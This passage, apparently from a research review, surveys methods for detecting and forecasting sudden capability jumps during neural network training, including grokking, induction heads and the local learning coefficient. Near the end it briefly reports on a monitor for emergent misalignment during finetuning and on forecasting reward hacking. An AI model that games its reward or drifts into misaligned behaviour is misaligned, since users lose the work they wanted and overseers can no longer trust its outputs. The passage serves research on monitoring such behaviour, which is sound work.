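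1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in which the slope of the loss changes fastest. Discard any along which the average loss rises over the run.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between checkpoints came from movement in that direction. The main term is the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved. A smaller term corrects for curvature.
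3. Add up these changes over time, which gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves change in similar ways at similar times.

The researchers first tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated, for example, the hundreds from the tens. It did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column, but POLCA did. The researchers also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

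| How they split the loss | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51% | 0% |
| By example and individual weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| By example and direction (POLCA) | 97% | 35.5% |

The result for carrying is good evidence that an average can hide the learning of a specific skill. The 35.5% figure is harder to interpret because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The figure therefore counts groups with late changes, whether or not those changes were abrupt. Loss can also fall along one direction while rising along another, in which case the model's answers might hardly change.

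The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar-looking items in lists. Along that direction, the loss on one group fell as the loss on the other rose.

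POLCA finds these changes after the fact, using directions collected throughout the run, and the researchers did not use it to predict a later jump. It also needs a lot of data, since in the addition experiment they measured the loss every 20 steps, which they say may be infeasible for larger models.

### When one jump has several causes

A sudden rise in a test score could come from several partial or simultaneous changes in the network just as well as from a single newly learned mechanism, as Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) warn in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They build on the quantization model but allow one unit to depend on another.

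The first experiment used 64 odd-or-even tasks that appeared at different frequencies. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical task. In a second experiment, each task combined a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. The loss on one such task fell when the network learned the first part, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the second. A pass-or-fail test might have recorded only the second drop.

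The researchers also searched the checkpoints of a small transformer trained to write numbers in words, and found 13 candidate units. Three formed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and most of the others formed between about steps 250 and 1,500. A simplified model built from these units predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. However, the method assumes that each prediction either uses a unit or doesn't, so it cannot establish that the transformer itself learned in discrete steps. The researchers have not yet tested the method on ordinary text or checked whether the same units appear in repeated runs.

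Their theory also corrects the forecast based on frequency alone. The time to learn a unit is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. A skill needed in 1% of examples should take as long to learn as one needed in 0.1% if it is ten times as difficult. Learning a useful component can reduce κ for a larger skill, so the network learns that skill sooner. A forecast made before the network learns the component may therefore predict too late a date for the larger skill.

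The order in which a network learns tasks can also depend on how often each appears in training. In one experiment, when composite tasks appeared about as often as the simpler tasks they were built on, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by a shortcut that bypassed the simpler tasks. A forecaster waiting for the simpler skill as a warning sign would have missed those jumps.

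## What can be measured inside a network before its behaviour changes?

In small networks, researchers have measured internal changes that began well before the corresponding change in behaviour. The longest lead was about 8,000 passes through the training data, in a network learning a kind of addition. In a study of larger language models, the internal structure and the ability it supports appeared at about the same time, so the structure would have given little warning. Some researchers interfered with a structure during training and changed when, or whether, the ability appeared, which is much stronger evidence that the two are connected than only watching the structure form.

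### Steady movement under a flat loss

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to tell whether the number of 1s at a few hidden positions in a random string of bits was odd or even. A partly correct rule is no more accurate than guessing. If the hidden positions are 3, 17 and 42, a rule that uses 3, 17 and 20 is right half the time, the same as a rule that uses three wrong positions. In most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

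Training does not appear to find the right positions by random search. A random search would finish within a tenth of its median time in about 7% of runs, but none of the researchers' million runs finished far ahead of the median. The length of the plateau also depended much more on a network's starting weights than on the order of its data.

The networks were in fact making steady progress that did not show in the error. The slope of the loss is slightly steeper for weights on relevant positions, so training strengthens those weights little by little. Barak and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified network, which divides the input into groups with one relevant position each, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the weights on irrelevant positions stay at 1, while the weight w on each relevant position follows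 dw/dt = w². The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), where t is roughly the fraction of the total learning time that has passed. For groups of 10,000 positions, this gives:

| Share of learning time | Weight on each relevant position | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 0.1% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled and the others have not moved, so a researcher could already find the answer by inspecting the weights. Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more groups, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or worse approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

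In ordinary networks, researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew during the plateau and distinguished networks that were learning the task from networks trained on noise, which is a basic check against false alarms. It can be calculated without knowing the hidden positions. However, these networks had only one thing to learn. A language model learns many things at once, so the same measurement would not show which ability was forming.

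### Grokking in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the long delay in grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted all of these pairs, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

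By analysing the finished network, the researchers found that it adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k·a/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. Whole turns make no difference, so the wrapping round happens automatically.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.
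4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. When all five frequencies are weighted equally, its average score is only 0.28.

The researchers then defined two progress measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output at the five frequencies, so this loss falls as the rotation method develops. For excluded loss, they removed only those parts and measured the loss on the training pairs. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers. Together the measures divided training into three phases:

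| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The rotation method develops over about 8,000 epochs with no visible effect on the network's performance on unseen pairs. That performance jumps during cleanup, when training removes the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, because the rotation method can work with smaller weights than memorisation can.

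The evidence that the finished network uses this method is strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Training with less weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and grokking did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. So weight decay affects the timing, but this does not isolate the growth of the circuit as the cause, because weight decay acts on the whole network.

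The two measures came from studying the network's internals, but they can be calculated from a checkpoint's output scores for every pair and the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies by analysing the finished network. They also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, which does not require knowing the frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

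Each measure is also specific to one algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that measuring how few frequencies dominate the weights was a good way to track grokking in modular addition, but that modular multiplication needed a different measure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even for addition, earlier studies found networks could learn a different mechanism when the training settings changed. A monitor built for one mechanism could therefore miss the same ability when a network acquires it another way.

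### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked a circuit of two attention heads through the training of 34 models, including large language models. In the sequence A B … A, the first head marks B as having followed A. At the second A, the other head, called the induction head, uses that mark to find B and predict it again.

To find induction heads, the researchers gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that should come next. They also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens, it was lower by about 0.4, which means the models typically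 gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability with the longer context. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the change also made the models better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

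The induction heads gave no clear advance warning. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, too few to show whether the heads or the ability came first. The two may also have appeared at about the same time because of a common cause. For example, models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would help them form induction heads and use context in other ways.

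Olsson and colleagues tested the connection between induction heads and in-context learning by changing the architecture. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" for each one. In the "smeared key" version, each head could learn to blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This made the first head unnecessary, so a model could form an induction head with a single layer. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, but those with smeared keys did, and deeper models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual.

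The causal evidence is good for small models. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so combining layers cannot explain its improvement. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The researchers did not run the removal experiments on the largest models, and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

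### Attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an internal change that came before the change in behaviour. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, and measured how often its attention heads linked a word to its grammatical neighbours. In a sentence about birds that build ugly nests, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "build". They also tested grammar directly, using many pairs of nearly identical sentences and checking whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher score.

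In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop, and scores on the grammar test began to rise later in it, so the rise in attention gave less than about 10,000 steps of warning. A live monitor would have given even less warning, because the researchers located each turning point by comparing the slopes before and after it, and the later slope takes time to observe.

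They then trained models with an added penalty or reward for grammatical attention. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Blocking this attention structure damages complex grammatical abilities, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary is too strong for the test as a whole. On that test, where guessing would score 50%, models with the structure suppressed kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also note that these models eventually found other ways to handle some of the grammar.

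Encouraging the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the loss much worse. Among ordinary runs with different seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with ability. A forecaster could therefore take the structure's appearance as a sign that grammatical ability was coming, but could not predict from its amount how good the model would be.

### Recall circuits and facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The model first learned which attributes were common overall. Its loss on the attributes then stayed at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. The model began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau.

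During the plateau, the model attended more and more to a person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models from scratch with the saved patterns in place of their own. The later in the plateau a pattern came from, the faster the new model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because the model was then attending to the type of attribute rather than to the name.

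This direct causal test shows that useful changes accumulate while the loss is flat. But a forecaster could have predicted the length of the plateau without looking inside the model, because it was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues also found the same three phases in recurrent networks, which process text without attention heads, so a monitor based on attention would not work there.

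### The local learning coefficient

A more general approach measures how many ways a network's weights can change without increasing the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked this during training with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same function.

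Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC (the full formula also has a logarithmic factor). These examples have two weights, x and y:

| Loss above the minimum | LLC | Volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1/100 |
| x² | 1/2 | 1/10 |
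| x⁴ | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

In the first case, changing either weight increases the loss. In the second, y can change freely, so the region shrinks more slowly and the LLC is lower. In the third, even x can move quite far before the loss increases much. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that the LLC equals half the number of parameters in a regular statistical model, but can be lower in other models. Researchers can therefore treat the LLC as a measure of the network's effective complexity.

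Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC from samples:

1. Start from the weights of a saved checkpoint.
2. Make many small, partly random changes that favour low loss, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited and subtract the checkpoint's own loss.
4. Multiply the difference by nβ, where n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the search favours low loss.

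If many changes are harmless, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. The researchers plotted the estimates over training and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

| Steps | Main change the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows another |
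| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues also found an early sign of the induction circuit in the second stage. The heads that would later form the circuit began to use the same part of the model's internal representation before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. In-context learning improved at least 2,000 steps later. However, the researchers needed results from later in training to know which heads to examine. Olsson and colleagues' checkpoints of large models were too far apart to reveal an order like this.

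The LLC also marked a change that ordinary tests would have missed. A second, smaller transformer had to predict the next value from examples of a linear rule. Its LLC fell substantially between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over this period, its predictions kept improving for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones.

The LLC can be measured without knowing the mechanism behind a change, unlike the measures for modular addition or induction heads. It might therefore help detect a change that nobody was looking for, but it does not identify what changed. In the language model, it fell while heads that attend to the previous token were forming, and the researchers do not know why. They expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to show up clearly. A narrow but dangerous ability might therefore develop without visibly affecting the curve.

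The estimates also take a lot of computation and are sensitive to the sampler's settings. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge on the right value, and that tuning it can take a lot of computation. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, tested it on cases with known answers. The results suggested that some estimates may be poor unless researchers tune the sampler separately for each network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler to keep its calculations stable, and used between 400 and 2,000 sampling steps depending on the experiment. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, whereas most checkpoints come from a network that is still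 improving. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless report stable estimates when the penalty on the sampler for moving away from the checkpoint is strong enough.

More detailed versions of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can help locate a change within a network. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates the LLC separately for each attention head, which revealed a previously unknown circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. This takes even more computing than estimating the LLC for the whole network, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

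Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour. They drew the stage boundaries from the LLC curve for the whole run, then looked for matching changes in behaviour and structure. Other seeds gave similar stages, which makes it less likely that the boundaries are an accident of one run. But a forecaster watching a live run would see only that the curve had levelled off, and could not tell from this how the model would change in the next stage.

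### Measures designed with hindsight

The main objection to this research, raised by Barez and colleagues, is that researchers derived most of the measures from finished mechanisms. In modular addition, for example, Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies because the final network used them. A measure chosen this way has to reach its final value, so it will almost certainly change at some point before or during the jump. The change alone is therefore weak evidence that the measure gives a useful warning.

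The objection does not undermine the causal experiments, whose results would hold even if nobody had noticed the internal change until after training. Using smeared keys changed the point in training at which in-context learning appeared, and using saved attention patterns removed the plateau in fact learning. Hindsight does not change the order of events either. When a measure rises thousands of steps before the loss on the relevant task begins to fall, part of the mechanism was in place before the loss fell.

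A fair test of early warning also needs to compare the internal measure with a smooth measure of behaviour, such as loss, and not only with accuracy, which Zhao (2026) calls a coarse instrument in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Modular addition and fact learning pass this test, because the loss on the relevant predictions was also flat.

Researchers rely less on hindsight once they understand a mechanism well enough to look for it in a new model. Olsson and colleagues worked out induction heads in small models before searching for them in larger ones, and Zucchet and colleagues knew from earlier work where recall circuits were likely to form. This approach works only if the new model uses a similar mechanism and keeps using it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that different components can take over an algorithm during training, and that some induction heads later change function. A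 monitor that tracked only the original heads could therefore show a decline even though the model kept the ability.

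## Can internal measurements forecast a jump before it happens?

Internal measurements can forecast a jump, but the best evidence so far comes from a single ability in tiny language models. A signal inside the network appeared about 1,000 training steps before a jump at around step 6,500, and forecasts based on it also worked in new runs with different settings. Other researchers have predicted whether a jump will happen but not when, or have found warning signs without checking how often the same signs appear in runs without a jump.

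### Will a network grok?

Grokking happens only under some training settings, and finding out which normally takes thousands of training steps. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict it sooner from the training loss, which they had seen oscillate in networks that later grokked.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the training loss, measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, and compared it with the network's accuracy on unseen pairs after 10,000 steps. Energy and accuracy formed similar-looking patterns across the grid of settings, so a researcher could guess after 4% of the run whether the network would generalise.

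The method doesn't predict when grokking will happen, and the evidence for it is mainly a visual comparison of charts. Notsawo and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from their results. High learning rates could strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking, and a run that failed within 10,000 steps might have generalised later. When the researchers damped the oscillations by limiting the size of the gradient, the networks still generalised, but took longer.

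### Estimating the delay from the weights

The size of the weights offers a way to predict when grokking will happen. After a network has memorised its training data, weight decay gradually shrinks the weights, and generalisation tends to come when they reach a particular size. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this into a formula for the delay between memorising and generalising:

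delay = (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

V measures the size of the weights and shrinks at rate γ. V_mem is its value when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_post is its estimated value at generalisation. If V shrinks by 0.1% per step and V_post is a tenth of V_mem, the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and generalising is about 2,300 steps.

In a test on 60 seeds, the formula overestimated the delay in 57 of them, with an average error of 34%. A jump forecast for 10,000 steps away would typically arrive after about 7,500. This is dangerous for someone who needs a warning, though a researcher waiting for a network to generalise would only run some extra training. Some error is unavoidable, since the delay itself varied by about 19% between seeds.

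The formula also fails on some tasks. According to *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), the weights grow instead of shrinking when a network learns sparse parity, the odd-or-even task with a few hidden positions. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that grokking can happen with weights above or below the usual size, and that keeping the weights large delays grokking without preventing it. A monitor set to trigger at the usual size could therefore miss the jump.

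### Long warnings with little information about timing

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a warning sign that does not rely on the size of the weights. Xu trained a checkpoint on two batches of data, trained the same checkpoint on those batches in the opposite order, and compared the results. A large difference means that the loss is strongly curved around the checkpoint. The warning was triggered when this difference reached ten times its early value and passed a fixed minimum. Xu had set this rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic and applied it here to two new tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

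The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs that grokked. At the slowest learning rates, it came within the first 3–5% of training time. However, such an early alarm may be of little use for predicting when the jump will come. In three bracket runs with the same settings, the alarm came at step 200 each time, but grokking came at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400.

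Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. A false positive is a warning in a run that never groks, so measuring the false-positive rate requires counting how many of the controls triggered the warning.

Whether an internal signal appears before or after a jump can also depend on the task. In modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the gap between the second and third strongest components of an attention matrix shrank about 1,000 steps before grokking. In Xu's command and bracket tasks, the gap shrank only after grokking.

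### Forecasting from the training recipe

A forecast based on a network's internals is useful only if it improves on what the training settings already predict. For induction heads, the settings predict a good deal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found an equation for the number of training tokens at which these heads form:

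N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size, the number of passages the model processes before each weight update. C is the context size, the number of tokens in each passage. T is a constant, e^13.26, or about 574,000. The researchers fitted the equation to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that model size made no detectable difference.

The equation follows from how the number of updates depends on batch size and context length, U = T/(B^0.37 · C^0.62). With a larger batch or context, the model sees more text per update, so the heads form after fewer updates. But the drop in updates doesn't fully offset the extra text per update, so the total number of tokens seen before the heads form still rises. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates by 23% and increases the total tokens by 55%.

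For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the two powers are about 5.7 and 13.9, so the heads should form after about 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the equation gives about 0.82 billion tokens. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested Pythia checkpoints and found almost no sign of induction at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong effect at about 2.1 billion. The table compares these figures and the averages from six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds each.

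| Batch size | Context size | Predicted tokens (millions) | Observed tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 | 426 |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 820 | 1,070–2,100 |

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. The values span a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and several predictions are wrong by 20% to 40%. Pythia is also not an independent test, because six of the 35 models used to fit the equation were Pythia models. When the researchers held out seven models at a time, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation among them.

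The equation's prediction seems too early for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first OLMo models saw about 4 million tokens per update. At that rate, for context sizes from 1,024 to 4,096, the equation predicts that induction heads start to form after 1.0 to 1.5 billion tokens. Howe found that the ability to copy was still below the chosen threshold at 8 billion tokens and passed it by 12 billion. Copying ability is a different measure from the start of head formation, but in Pythia both rose between the same two checkpoints, so this difference is unlikely to explain an error of more than a factor of five. The equation may be missing an important variable, such as the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained themselves.

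The training text also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred within a passage and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed only when the second rate was at least roughly 0.156 / r^0.378, where r is the first rate. For example, if 10% of tokens are repeats, that match has to occur about 37% of the time, while if half are repeats, about 20% is enough. A developer could measure both rates before training starts.

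None of this distinguishes between runs that share a recipe. In the six settings with three seeds, the standard deviation in formation time ranged from 2% to 16%. An internal measurement has to predict some of that remaining variation.

### Forecasting each run separately

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language whose passages often repeated themselves. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of this previous-token head as the warning. Howe defined the jump as the point when the model could copy from a repeated sequence well enough to gain an advantage of at least 2 in loss, which corresponds to giving the correct tokens about 7.4 times as much probability.

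The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Models with an earlier warning almost always had an earlier jump, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the jump, or about 15% of the training up to the jump.

Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. It ranked the runs by jump time as well as the real forecast did, but its median lead time was 50 steps and at worst it came 25 steps after the jump, so it was a nowcast. The models' slight copying ability before the jump did not help predict its timing (correlation −0.03).

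A monitor for misbehaviour during finetuning shows why researchers need to report lead time as well as accuracy. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses internal measurements to estimate how often a model will behave in a misaligned way, and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 6%. In 24 held-out runs where both the estimate and the true rate passed 6%, the alarm came early in four, on time in 16 and late in four. The monitor was a good detector, with no alarms in runs that stayed below the threshold, but its median lead time was zero.

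Someone who had trained Howe's models before would already know that the jump usually comes between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. To find out how much the warning could narrow that range, Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of a forecast interval, aiming for 90% coverage. The jump fell inside the interval in all 15 other runs. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the full range.

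Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training any new models. The rule predicted a jump 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. In a blind test with a wider network and less repetitive text, it was right in all ten runs. In another blind test, with a different artificial language, it was right in nine out of ten. The median lead times were again about 1,000 steps. Because Howe could not adjust the rule to fit these runs, they are strong evidence that it can predict jumps before they happen.

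### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Howe tested for false alarms by training 15 models that could not develop induction heads, since an alarm that went off in every run would also precede every jump. Ten were trained on text without repetition, so copying had no benefit. The other five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. In the artificial language, the next token depended only on the current one except where text repeated, so the head helped only with repetition. Howe then designed a "trap language" in which the next token depended on both the current token and the one before it, which made the head useful for ordinary prediction. Howe trained ten models on a version of this language that did not allow induction to develop, and all ten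 set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe fixed the problem by raising an alarm only when the previous-token head had formed and the model could already copy slightly at the same checkpoint. This combined alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction could develop, it predicted the order of the jumps exactly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Copying behaviour alone also gave false alarms, in two out of ten runs. The best forecast therefore combined an internal measurement with a test of outputs, even though early outputs had been useless for timing the jump in the simpler language.

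Across all of Howe's experiments, the appropriate alarm gave no false warnings in 33 blocked runs. This is encouraging, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 4% chance of giving none in 33 runs. The one-layer models were also easy cases, because the circuit could not begin to form in them. Natural text is probably more like the trap language, since the previous word helps predict the next one for many reasons, so the previous-token head would probably be a poor alarm by itself in a real language model.

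### From a fixed gap to a ratio

The gap of about 975 steps depended on how fast the models learned. Howe found that halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The original rule would have failed in those runs.

The ratio between the two times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a median of 84% of the way to the jump (range 74% to 90%), so the jump came at 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step. Howe noticed this pattern in existing results, then set the range before testing it on five new runs with a learning rate that no earlier run had used. Those jumps came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the warning step, well within the range.

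| Warning step | Earliest forecast | Median forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,190 | 1,360 |
| 5,500 | 6,105 | 6,545 | 7,480 |
| 50,000 | 55,500 | 59,500 | 68,000 |

The ratio works for more recipes than the fixed gap, but it is less precise. After a warning at step 5,500, the forecast window is 1,375 steps wide, nearly as wide as the full range of jump times in the original 30 runs. The ratio therefore adds little for a recipe that a developer has already run many times, and is more useful for a new recipe with no earlier jumps to go by.

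Howe does not know why the warning comes about 84% of the way to the jump, or whether the figure would be similar for other abilities. One hypothesis is that different skills compete for the same weights, which delays the jump.

### A quiet monitor can fail when the recipe changes

The same paper includes 466 training runs on grokking, in modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. In some runs, Howe intervened in training, for example by holding the size of the weights fixed. These interventions changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100.

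On handwritten digits, a monitor that combined several internal signals gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking. Howe had tuned it on ordinary runs to give few false alarms, and its median lead time fell to zero on runs with interventions. The monitor had avoided false alarms partly by checking the size of the weights, and the interventions broke the usual link between weight size and generalisation.

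A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning in these runs, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe balanced warning time and false alarms better by combining this probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that grokking was possible. The combined monitor gave 12,400 steps of warning because the range was based on knowledge of the mechanism rather than a fit to ordinary runs.

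Other monitors failed even when the training recipe stayed the same. In modular arithmetic, Howe found no monitor that kept false alarms at or below 5%, because some networks that would never generalise showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before their jumps. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, and would have looked like the best warning sign without tests on new runs and blocked runs. But it raised false alarms in the new runs, and had mostly been detecting which runs had interventions.

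### Why most of the evidence is still retrospective

Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient. They report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

Howe's results are compatible with this conclusion, since they are an exception for one ability and depended on retrospective research. Olsson and colleagues had described the induction circuit in 2022, so Howe knew which head to monitor. To forecast another ability in the same way, researchers would first have to study a model that already has it and work out which structures form as the ability develops.

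Howe also checked whether the order of events was the same in larger public models. In Pythia, the previous-token head had clearly formed by 1.07 billion tokens, one checkpoint before the jump in copying. In OLMo 2, the head had formed at 1 billion tokens, when the copying ability was still absent. Howe had fixed the thresholds before testing the OLMo models, so this is good evidence that the head forms first beyond the small models too. The results do not show that the head can be used to predict when an individual run will jump, because all five Pythia models that Howe tested jumped between the same two checkpoints, leaving no differences in timing to predict.

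Some forecasts for later stages of training are more developed. Barez and colleagues describe one for reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing what users want. It uses signals such as uncertainty in the reward model and the variety of the model's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the forecast would correctly identify which was which about 82% of the time. Predicting this change in behaviour during reinforcement learning is a different problem from predicting a new ability in pretraining.

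### What stands in the way at frontier scale

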